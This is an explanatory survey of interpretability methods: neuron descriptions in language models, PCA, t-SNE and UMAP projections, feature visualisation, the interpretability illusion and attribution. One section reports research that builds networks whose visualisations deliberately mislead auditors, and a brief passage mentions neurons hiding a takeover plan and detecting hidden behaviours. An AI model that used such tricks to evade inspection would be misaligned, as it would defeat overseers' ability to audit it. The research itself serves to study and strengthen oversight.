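A vague description is less likely to pass the second and third tests. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a description as vague as "American states" would separate most passages about Colorado from most other passages. The repair test requires a description to predict the strength of each activation well enough for the rest of the network to use the prediction.

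The results also depend on which texts the researchers chose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, because one reason to study a network's internals is to predict its behavior in unfamiliar situations. The average loss can hide poor results on such texts. If the loss stayed the same on 99% of texts and almost quadrupled on the other 1%, the average would rise by only about 2.9%.

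### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Most audits examine what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what the neuron then adds to the residual stream, which can be simpler. For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

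This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds −w and never w. Someone who interpreted w without checking the sign would get the neuron's effect backwards.

Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to interpret the vectors that neurons add. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. So a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have one consistent effect. Their standard differs from Cammarata's, so the 1% can't be compared directly with his 90%.

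Even if every neuron had one meaning, there could still be superposition in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and all of them write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed each model's loss to rise by up to 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models, which use the whole MLP for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed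 per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Goodfire's 7.8% also doesn't count the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If we include its neurons, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient and lowers the figure to 12%, still well below the share that any of the Gemma 3 models needed.

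The router may partly explain why neurons in mixture-of-experts models look selective. If it sends mostly French text to one expert, every neuron in that expert will look selective for French. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated the check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

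These results are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, because a model can use 286,000 neurons that each have a clear meaning. But a list of 286,000 labelled neurons is too long for a person to read as an explanation of a single token, which makes those meanings less useful.

### Complete descriptions and combinations of neurons

A short description of a neuron can be accurate but incomplete. Even with complete descriptions of every neuron, we might not know what several of them do together. The evidence is best for the claim that most neurons have a useful short description, at least for their strong activations, and weaker for broader claims.

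Nanda worries mainly about these further claims. Hindustan Times reports his view that researchers may be able to understand some of what a neuron does, but would find it hard to guarantee that they haven't missed anything. In the newspaper's example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The 73% repair score doesn't resolve this worry, because it leaves more than a quarter of the repairable damage unexplained and comes from testing one neuron at a time.

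Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the most capable models, *Media Monitor* reports. This figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because knowing a neuron's main job is only a small part of knowing how a network computes its output. Cammarata argues that understanding some neurons makes others easier to understand, because each one limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He thinks that mapping the whole network may therefore be easier than searching it for something vague like "deception". He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs highly speculative, and nobody has yet mapped a large language model in this way.

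Some smaller groups of neurons do a single job, such as the 28 that Llama-3.1-8B uses to add numbers, months and hours. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is encouraging because the fact would be much harder to trace if each neuron appeared to be about something else. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva start with groups of neurons as their unit of analysis.

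People can also use neurons without fully understanding them. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* selects neurons by what activates them and what they add to the residual stream, and uses them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further.

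## Projecting a latent space onto a plane

Researchers often use a scatter plot to see how a network arranges its inputs relative to one another, which studying neurons one at a time doesn't show. Each point is one input, coloured by class, and inputs that the network represents similarly should land close together. But reducing a latent vector of, say, 768 numbers to two coordinates loses information. Three widely used methods, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, differ in what they keep.

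### PCA and the directions of greatest variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average latent vector from every vector and finds the direction along which the results vary most. It then finds the direction with the most remaining variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together. If the variances along them are v₁, v₂, …, v_d, a plot of the first two keeps this share of the total:

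(v₁ + v₂) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_d)

In the colour encoder from the first section, red, orange and blue had the latent vectors (4, 3), (3, 4) and (3, −4). The variance is 0.22 in z₁ and 12.67 in z₂, so the first principal component lies almost entirely along z₂ and keeps 99% of the variance.

Principal components, like cosine similarity, depend on the scale of the coordinates. If the encoder multiplies z₁ by 10 and the decoder undoes this, the outputs don't change, but the first component becomes 0.89z₁ + 0.46z₂ and keeps only 74% of the variance. So a direction with high variance doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the network's output.

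One advantage of PCA is that each axis is a known weighted sum of coordinates. Another is that leaving out directions can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two clusters that are far apart in a PCA plot are at least that far apart in the latent space. Clusters that overlap in the plot may still be separate in a direction that it leaves out.

### Four colours that don't fit on a page

White (1, 1, 1), red (1, 0, 0), green (0, 1, 0) and blue (0, 0, 1) are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, each √2 from the others. No four points in a plane can be equidistant, so any flat plot of these colours distorts some of the distances. Their variance is the same in every direction, so projecting them onto any plane keeps two thirds of it. If we leave out the amount of blue, the four colours form a square, and red looks 41% further from green than from white. If we instead look along the line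 from black to white, red, green and blue form a triangle with white in the middle. The two plots are equally good by PCA's criterion, the variance they keep, but only the second makes white look like a central colour.

In general, n + 1 equidistant points need n dimensions. To see why, put one point at the origin and let the others be n vectors of length 1. Each pair of these is also a distance of 1 apart, which makes their dot product ½. The squared length of c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ, where the v's now stand for these vectors, is then

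½(c₁² + … + cₙ²) + ½(c₁ + … + cₙ)²

This is zero only if every c is zero, so no vector is a combination of the others, and together they span n dimensions.

Points in a latent space can be nearly equidistant. Random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so vectors of equal length along them are all nearly the same distance apart. In a flat plot of 10,000 equidistant points, some pair must appear at least 99 times as far apart as another. If we draw a disc around each point, with the smallest distance between plotted points as its diameter, the discs can't overlap, so 10,000 of them need a region about 100 times as wide as one disc.

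### t-SNE: matching neighbour probabilities

A plane can't preserve every distance, so t-SNE concentrates on keeping neighbours together. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced it in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It first turns the distances between latent vectors into probabilities. The probability that xᵢ picks xⱼ as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

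where k runs over all the other points. The value σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of xᵢ reaches. The user doesn't choose it directly but sets a perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, and the program finds the σᵢ that produces it. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of these probabilities in bits. If 30 points were equally likely and the rest impossible, it would be 30, so it works as a soft count of neighbours. In dense regions σᵢ comes out small, and in sparse ones large.

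The method then averages the two directions, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n for n points, and places the points at random positions y near the centre of the plot. There it uses a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs. Gradient descent moves the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the q's are from the p's:

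KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This sum penalizes placing neighbours too far apart more than it penalizes placing points too close together. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 is too far apart and contributes 0.23. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1 is too close together and contributes −0.02, so the only penalty for this error comes from leaving less probability for other pairs.

The two formulas differ because a plane has too little room for points at moderate distances. An earlier version of the method used a Gaussian in the plot as well, and points crowded together in the middle. A similarity one hundredth of the maximum corresponds to a distance of 2.1 under that Gaussian and 9.9 under the newer formula, and the extra distance opens gaps between clusters.

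Van der Maaten and Hinton applied t-SNE to 6,000 images of handwritten digits and got an almost perfect separation of the ten digits, without using the labels to place the points. They also tested a variant that used all 60,000 images. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest point had an error rate of 5.13% on the two plotted coordinates, compared with 5.75% on the original 784 pixel values, so the plot kept the neighbour information needed for this task.

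### UMAP: a graph and its layout

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) described a faster method in *UMAP*. It starts by linking each point to its k nearest neighbours. The link from xᵢ to a neighbour xⱼ at distance dᵢⱼ has the weight

w = exp(−max(0, dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, so the link to that neighbour has a weight of 1. UMAP sets σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k, which is 4 for 16 neighbours. The link from one point to another can have a different weight from the link back. UMAP combines the two weights a and b as a + b − ab, so 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.7.

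The next step is to lay the graph out in the plane. Two plotted points have a link strength ν that falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart, and UMAP minimises

C = Σ [ w log(w/ν) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − ν)) ]

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. To save time, the program pushes each point away from only a small random sample of the others. With this shortcut, McInnes and colleagues plotted three million word vectors of 300 numbers each in about 200 minutes, while a t-SNE program took several days. The random sampling also makes the plot slightly different on every run.

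A further setting, min-dist, controls how tightly points can pack together in the plot. McInnes and colleagues call it essentially aesthetic.

### What size, gaps and shapes can mean

| In the plot | PCA | t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a cluster | Its spread along the two directions shown | Not a measure of its spread in the latent space |
| Gap between clusters | A minimum for the real distance | A hint that they share few neighbours, but its width is not a distance |
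| Overlap | Possibly separate in another direction | Possibly separate in the latent space |
| Shape | A projection of the real shape | Possibly real, possibly noise or a result of the settings |
| Axes | Known sums of coordinates | No meaning |

Cluster size is unreliable because both nonlinear methods adjust to local density. If every distance inside an isolated cluster grew tenfold, σᵢ would grow tenfold too, and the probabilities or weights inside the cluster would stay the same.

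A projection can show structure that isn't in the data. McInnes and colleagues applied UMAP to colours drawn uniformly at random from the cube of all red, green and blue values, which has no clusters or curves. With few neighbours per point, UMAP still produced structure, which they compare to seeing constellations in the stars. UMAP can also break up real shapes, such as a Swiss roll, which is a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. A perfect method would unroll the sheet, but with some settings UMAP cuts it into separate islands.

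Even a real cluster may not be the group a reader expects. Van der Maaten and Hinton plotted ten pictures of each of 40 people's faces, and some people's pictures formed two clusters, usually because the person faced a different way in some of them.

### Measured distortion and the elephant

The best-known dispute about these plots comes from biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and plot the cells with the same methods. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, a cell keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours.

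The plots also distorted larger-scale relationships. Rankings of cell types by their distance from one another had a correlation of 0.4 or less between the plots and the data. Within groups of roughly equidistant cells, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew by a factor of 4 to 200 in the plots. In one case, two methods of merging datasets had mixed the cells about equally well, but the UMAP plots made one result look well mixed and the other unmixed.

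Part of this comes from the earlier PCA step, which reduced the data to 50 dimensions and lost many neighbours, particularly in large datasets. Chari and Pachter also say that preserving the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would require at least 1,842 dimensions. But that many dimensions is guaranteed to be enough for any 10,000 points, and data with a simpler structure can need far fewer.

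As part of their argument, they used a network that arranged cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced this result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours in the plot. The predictions were correct more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% of the time for the elephant and for two-dimensional PCA. Most of a cell's neighbours in the plot were not its neighbours in the full data, but they were usually cells of the same type. The cell types came from clustering, which could favour plots with clear clusters, so Lause and colleagues also simulated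 cells of known types and reached the same conclusion.

This is a good answer to the elephant, but it doesn't address the rest of the criticism, and Lause and colleagues agree that the plots distort distances and shouldn't be used for later calculations. The two groups still disagree about using the plots for exploration. Chari and Pachter consider this counterproductive, while Lause and colleagues recommend the plots for forming hypotheses, as long as researchers then test these in the full data.

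The geometry and the advice to test hypotheses by means other than the plot also apply to neural networks, though the numbers may not. Researchers ran such tests on the ring of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Moving the points and retraining

A plot of the latent space normally has no effect on the network, but *Projective Latent Interventions for Understanding and Fine-tuning Classifiers* (Hinterreiter, Streit and Kainz, 2020) uses it as a training target. A user drags clusters to new positions, and further training changes the classifier so that its latent vectors project to those positions.

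Ordinary t-SNE can't do this, because it produces a list of positions and no formula for getting from a latent vector to its position. Hinterreiter and colleagues therefore trained a small second network, Ẽ, to do the projection, with the t-SNE divergence as its loss. (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021) describe a neural-network version of UMAP in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*.) Gradients can pass through Ẽ, so a change in the plot becomes a change in the classifier's weights. The new loss is

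L = (1 − λ) L_class + λ ‖Ẽ(h) − y′‖²

where L_class is the usual classification loss, h is the latent vector for an image and y′ is the position the user wants for it. If an image sits at (2, 1) and its target is (5, 5), the second term is 3² + 4² = 25, multiplied by λ.

On handwritten digits, the clusters moved roughly where Hinterreiter and colleagues had put them, while accuracy changed by at most a few percent over a wide range of λ. They think this was because the network had spare capacity. On small colour photographs, they pulled the clusters for trucks and cars apart. The resulting plot matched their arrangement less closely than it had for the digits, but the F1 scores for these two classes, which combine precision and recall, were about 5% higher in relative terms than after ordinary training of the same length.

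Hinterreiter and colleagues' main test used ultrasound images of fetuses, sorted into six standard views. After five passes through the training data, the classifier confused the three heart views, two of which were comparatively rare. They tightened the clusters for these two, moved them apart and trained for seven more passes with λ = 0.1. They also trained a second copy for seven more passes in the ordinary way. Precision is the share of images assigned to a view that belong to it, and recall is the share of a view's images that the classifier assigns to it.

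| Heart view | Precision, ordinary | Precision, with intervention | Recall, ordinary | Recall, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four chambers | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Right outflow tract or three vessels | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Left outflow tract | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The average F1 score for the heart views was 0.80, compared with 0.75 after ordinary training. For the other views, it was 0.95, compared with 0.96. But the classifier found fewer images of the left outflow tract, one of the two views the intervention was meant to help. In other runs, some views improved much more, but others often got worse. Hinterreiter and colleagues compared the method only with ordinary training, so the experiment can't show whether it works better than simpler remedies for rare classes, such as giving their images more weight in the loss.

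The latent vectors in this test were the classifier's six final scores, one per view, and the last layer also worked best for the colour photographs. The results therefore provide little evidence about reorganising a wide hidden layer. Large changes to the plot were not well preserved after retraining, since t-SNE mainly records local relationships. A change that looks sensible in the plot can also conflict with the classification task. Hinterreiter and colleagues consider such conflicts informative because they can reveal an inflexible network or a misleading plot.

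The requested plot doesn't guarantee the intended latent space either. Many latent vectors map to the same point on it, so retraining can satisfy the second term in many ways. Hinterreiter and colleagues also drew the new plot with the old Ẽ, which they had trained on the classifier's outputs from before retraining. Chari and Pachter found a related problem with UMAP. When they used a projection fitted to cells to plot evenly distributed random points, the plotted points had a structure like that of the cells.

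## Visualising what a neuron or direction responds to

A projection shows which inputs a network represents in similar ways, but not what activates a particular neuron. To find out, researchers look at inputs that activate the neuron strongly, which they find in a dataset or create from scratch. If the network generates images, they can also change one latent coordinate and see how the image changes.

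### Searching a dataset

The simplest method is to run a large dataset through the network, record a unit's activation for every input and look at the inputs with the highest values. In an image network, the unit is usually a channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. Researchers average the channel's activation over those positions. To study a direction v, they rank the inputs by the dot product h·v instead.

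The first coordinate of the colour encoder was z₁ = 4r − 2g + 3b. In a dataset of red, orange and blue, red has the highest value, 4, so z₁ might look like a red detector.

Dataset examples are real inputs, and researchers can also look at inputs that activate the unit only moderately. But searching a dataset can find only the inputs it contains, and it doesn't separate properties that occur together. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually show the rest of the face, so a unit that responds to the eyes and one that responds to the whole face could have the same top examples.

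### Creating an input by gradient ascent

Activation maximisation, or feature visualisation, keeps the weights fixed and changes the input x to raise a unit's activation a(x):

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

For z₁, the gradient is (4, −2, 3) everywhere. If we start from grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with η = 0.05, the first step gives (0.7, 0.4, 0.65) and raises z₁ from 2.5 to 3.95. After five steps, with every value kept between 0 and 1, we reach magenta, (1, 0, 1), where z₁ is 7. Magenta wasn't in the dataset, so searching the dataset could not have found it.

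With a real image network, this procedure mostly produces noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017) relates the noise to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that strongly alter a network's output but look meaningless to people. To get recognisable pictures, researchers add penalties. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, maximises

a(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

The first penalty discourages extreme pixel values. The second, total variation, adds √(p² + q²) for each pixel, where p and q are its differences from the pixels below it and to its right. If these are 0.3 and 0.4, the pixel adds 0.5. The full procedure is:

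1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Shift, scale and rotate it slightly at random, then crop it to the network's input size.
3. Run it through the network and compute the objective.
4. Change the pixels a little in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The random shifts help because a fine pattern that works only in one exact position stops working when it moves.

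Penalties also affect the picture. If we maximise z₁ − 4(r² + g² + b²), the best colour changes from magenta to a dark purple, (0.5, 0, 0.375), with more red than blue. A total variation penalty suppresses real edges along with noise. Some researchers instead search only among the outputs of an image generator. This gives realistic pictures, but it can be unclear which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

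The same method works for directions. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises the cosine similarity between an image's latent vector and a direction that represents a concept such as "boat".

A single picture may show only one of the things a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several pictures at once and adds a term that rewards differences between them. The varied pictures suggested that one unit in InceptionV1 responds to fur texture, whereas a single picture had suggested the tops of dogs' heads. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with fur texture, and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

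The picture with the highest activation isn't always the clearest. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region known to respond to faces, the most recognisable face came from a run that didn't reach the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing pictures by eye from several runs, but this makes it easy for researchers to choose the one that best fits what they already believe.

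### Latent traversal

In a generative model, a decoder D turns a latent vector z into an image. Latent traversal changes one coordinate while keeping the others fixed, and decodes the result each time:

x(t) = D(z + t·eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and t runs through a range such as −3 to 3. If the images differ only in, say, the angle of a face, coordinate i probably controls that angle, at least near the starting point.

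The other two methods show what makes a coordinate large, whereas traversal shows how the decoder uses it. The earlier autoencoder used z₃ to store which camera took each picture, so the top examples for z₃ would all come from one camera. Traversing z₃ wouldn't change the output, because the decoder doesn't use z₃.

Traversal doesn't solve the rotation problem. In the autoencoder for mixtures of red and blue, raising the first coordinate adds red. After the 45-degree rotation, raising z₁ by 0.2 adds 0.14 to red and subtracts 0.14 from blue. A large t can also produce latent vectors unlike any the decoder received in training, so strange images at the ends of the range may reveal little about ordinary inputs.

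### Activation atlases

An activation atlas gives an overview of a whole layer. To make one, researchers collect the layer's latent vectors for many images, project them onto a plane with a method such as UMAP, and divide the plane into a grid. They average the original latent vectors in each cell and use activation maximisation to create a picture for each average. Neighbouring pictures on the resulting map usually show related things.

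The atlas has the same distortions as the projection, and averaging adds another. Suppose a cell contained only red and blue, with latent vectors (4, 3) and (3, −4). Their average is (3.5, −0.5), and the colour whose latent vector has the largest dot product with it is magenta. The map would then show magenta for that cell, although none of its inputs is magenta.

### Whether the pictures help people predict activations

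If optimised pictures explain a unit, people who have seen them should be better at predicting what activates it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference pictures for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They did well with optimised pictures, but they did better and were about 3.7 seconds faster with the dataset images that activated the unit most. Experts did no better than lay people.

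The main advantage of optimised pictures may be that they separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely occurs alongside the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered a square in a different place on each of two copies of a photograph, then asked participants which copy activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, should predict that covering the eyes reduces its activation more than covering the ears.

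| Task (guessing gives 50%) | No reference pictures | Optimised pictures | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, with only one reference picture | Not tested | 65% | 73% |
| Choose between two covered copies | 60% | 68% | 66–67% |

The optimised pictures did help in the last task, but no more than dataset examples, so the experiment did not show the expected advantage.

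*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that none of the nine networks it tested was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest, even though larger networks have more units to divide their features among. The study repeated the photograph task on 767 units. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1. Dataset examples were again more helpful than optimised pictures.

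With dataset examples, people were right about 80% of the time, but they were choosing between the photographs with the most extreme activations in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy dropped sharply with dataset examples and fell almost to chance with optimised pictures. Knowing what activates a unit most therefore did little to help people predict its more ordinary activations. These results concern single units in image networks, the largest of which was small by current standards.

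### Pictures that have nothing to do with ordinary inputs

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose optimised pictures are wrong on purpose. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an optimised picture, and combined the three into a new unit:

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

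Suppose k is 100, F is 8 and D is 3. For a photograph, the first term is zero, so A equals F, which is 8, whereas for an optimised picture the second term is zero, so A equals D, which is 3. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a picture of a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 a circuit like this, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, the optimised pictures showed the Mona Lisa. A second method, which needed no classifier, added a component to each unit that stays at zero unless the activation is higher than natural images produce. Optimised pictures produce such activations, so all 512 units in one layer of another network got nearly identical pictures. That network's accuracy didn't change.

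A company could in principle use these tricks to hide something from an auditor. The tricks show that the pictures can be unrelated to a network's ordinary behaviour, but not that this happens in networks nobody has tampered with.

Geirhos and colleagues checked an ordinary network, InceptionV1, by optimising a picture for each class in its last layer. If the picture for "cat" activates the cat unit through the same processing as a photograph of a cat, the two should activate similar units in earlier layers. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a class's picture resembled those for photographs of that class no more than photographs of different classes resembled each other. The similarity rose only in the last third. This is good evidence against using such a picture to explain how the network recognises real cats, though the check covered only one method and only units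 in the last layer.

### Why the highest and lowest points aren't enough

Even perfect activation maximisation wouldn't show how a neuron or direction responds to inputs between the extremes. For example, z₁ = 4r − 2g + 3b and u = r − 2g + 6b both reach their maximum of 7 at magenta and their minimum of −2 at green, so their pictures and extreme values are identical. But red gives 4 for z₁, which is closer to the maximum, and 1 for u, which is closer to the minimum. Someone with only the pictures and the extreme values couldn't tell whether the response to red was closer to the maximum or the minimum.

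Geirhos and colleagues prove much more general results of this kind. Guessing that a unit's activation is always midway between its minimum and maximum gives an error of at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only the two extreme inputs and their values can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that the activation never decreases when an input increases. The two extremes are enough to determine the function if it is known to be constant, or known to be a straight line with a single input.

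The theorems concern guarantees that hold for every possible input, so they don't contradict the human experiments. People can do better than chance on photographs because they also know what photographs usually look like and what networks tend to learn. But the theorems imply that better optimisation alone can't make the pictures reliable for an unknown network.

### The interpretability illusion

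Dataset examples avoid unnatural pictures, but the pattern they show can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from Quora, these were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, they began with a date and described an event, and in novels they described people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have drawn a clear but wrong conclusion about what the neuron responds to.

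The colour encoder can produce the same illusion. The top example for z₁ is red in a dataset of reds and oranges, but blue in a dataset of blues and greens.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in each set of ten sentences, without telling them how the set was chosen. Both readers found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

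"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives three reasons why the sentences furthest along a direction can mislead readers about what it encodes. Each dataset occupies its own region of the latent space, so these sentences differ from one dataset to another. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the top ten often share a topic unrelated to the direction. Finally, readers sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

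Some directions kept a consistent meaning across datasets. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and common words, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets, far more than expected by chance. Within a single dataset, this held for 23–30% of pairs, so most of these relationships don't carry over to all the other datasets.

The neurons in this experiment are coordinates of the layer's output, not hidden units of an MLP, so there was less reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in InceptionV1 often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

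### Testing a hypothesis from a picture

The best defence of these pictures is that they suggest hypotheses that other methods can test. Geirhos and colleagues accept this use but advise against treating the pictures as confirmation. They recommend combining the pictures with dataset examples, though they note that others have found ways to manipulate dataset examples too.

One test is to try new inputs on which rival hypotheses disagree. A red detector should give a low value for blue, but z₁ is 3 for blue, nearly as high as for red. The new inputs should include some that the hypothesis predicts will activate the unit only weakly and, for a language model, other kinds of text. A second test is to ablate or change the unit, see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, and compare the effect with that of changing random directions.

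Researchers now often apply these methods to sparse features, directions that a second model learns from a network's latent vectors. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studied such features in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. For one feature, the optimised pictures clearly showed a human figure at two of the three stages where the feature was most active, and the dataset examples also contained people. But changing the feature during generation mostly produced uniform grey-blue images. The pictures and examples both suggest that the feature responds to people, but its effect on the output remains unclear.

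Flovik got clearer results with a ten-class image classifier. For one sparse feature, activation maximisation turned random noise first into circles and then into objects with the texture of a golf ball. He then tested features by changing the classifier's final weights. Weakening the main feature for churches reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other classes. The edit rescales whole coordinates of the latent vector, which other features may share, so it doesn't cleanly isolate one feature.

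Another feature's top examples were churches and petrol pumps shaped like towers, which suggested that the classifier used it to recognise both. When Flovik weakened this feature, accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches, probably because the classifier could also recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass.

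## Feature attribution, and losses that act on attributions

Attribution scores each part of a given input by how much it contributed to the output, whereas feature visualisation looks for inputs that activate a unit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input variable, that accounts for the output F(x) relative to the output at a baseline x′. The baseline represents the absence of information, and is often a black image for photographs. Researchers can also use these scores in a training loss.

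### Three answers for one function

Suppose a network scores how purple a mixture of red and blue is:

f(r, b) = min(r, b, 0.4)

A small ReLU network can compute this exactly because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The colour (0.8, 1) scores 0.4, and black, (0, 0), scores 0.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂r and ∂f/∂b. Both are zero here, because a slight change in either colour leaves the score at 0.4. Sundararajan and colleagues consider such zeros a defect. They require a variable to have a nonzero attribution if the input and its baseline differ only in that variable and produce different outputs. The gradient can break this rule wherever a function levels off.

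Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

At a fraction α of the way from black, the colour is (0.8α, α). There is less red than blue, so the score rises with red until red reaches 0.4, halfway along the path. The gradient for red is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the rest, so red's attribution is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The gradient for blue is 0 throughout, so blue's attribution is 0.

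Shapley values come from game theory. To compute them, we switch the variables from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, record how much each switch changes the output, and average each variable's changes over all possible orders. For example, the output might rise by 0.4 only once both red and blue have been switched. Whichever is switched first then adds nothing and the other adds 0.4, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2.

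| Method | Red | Blue | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shapley values | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

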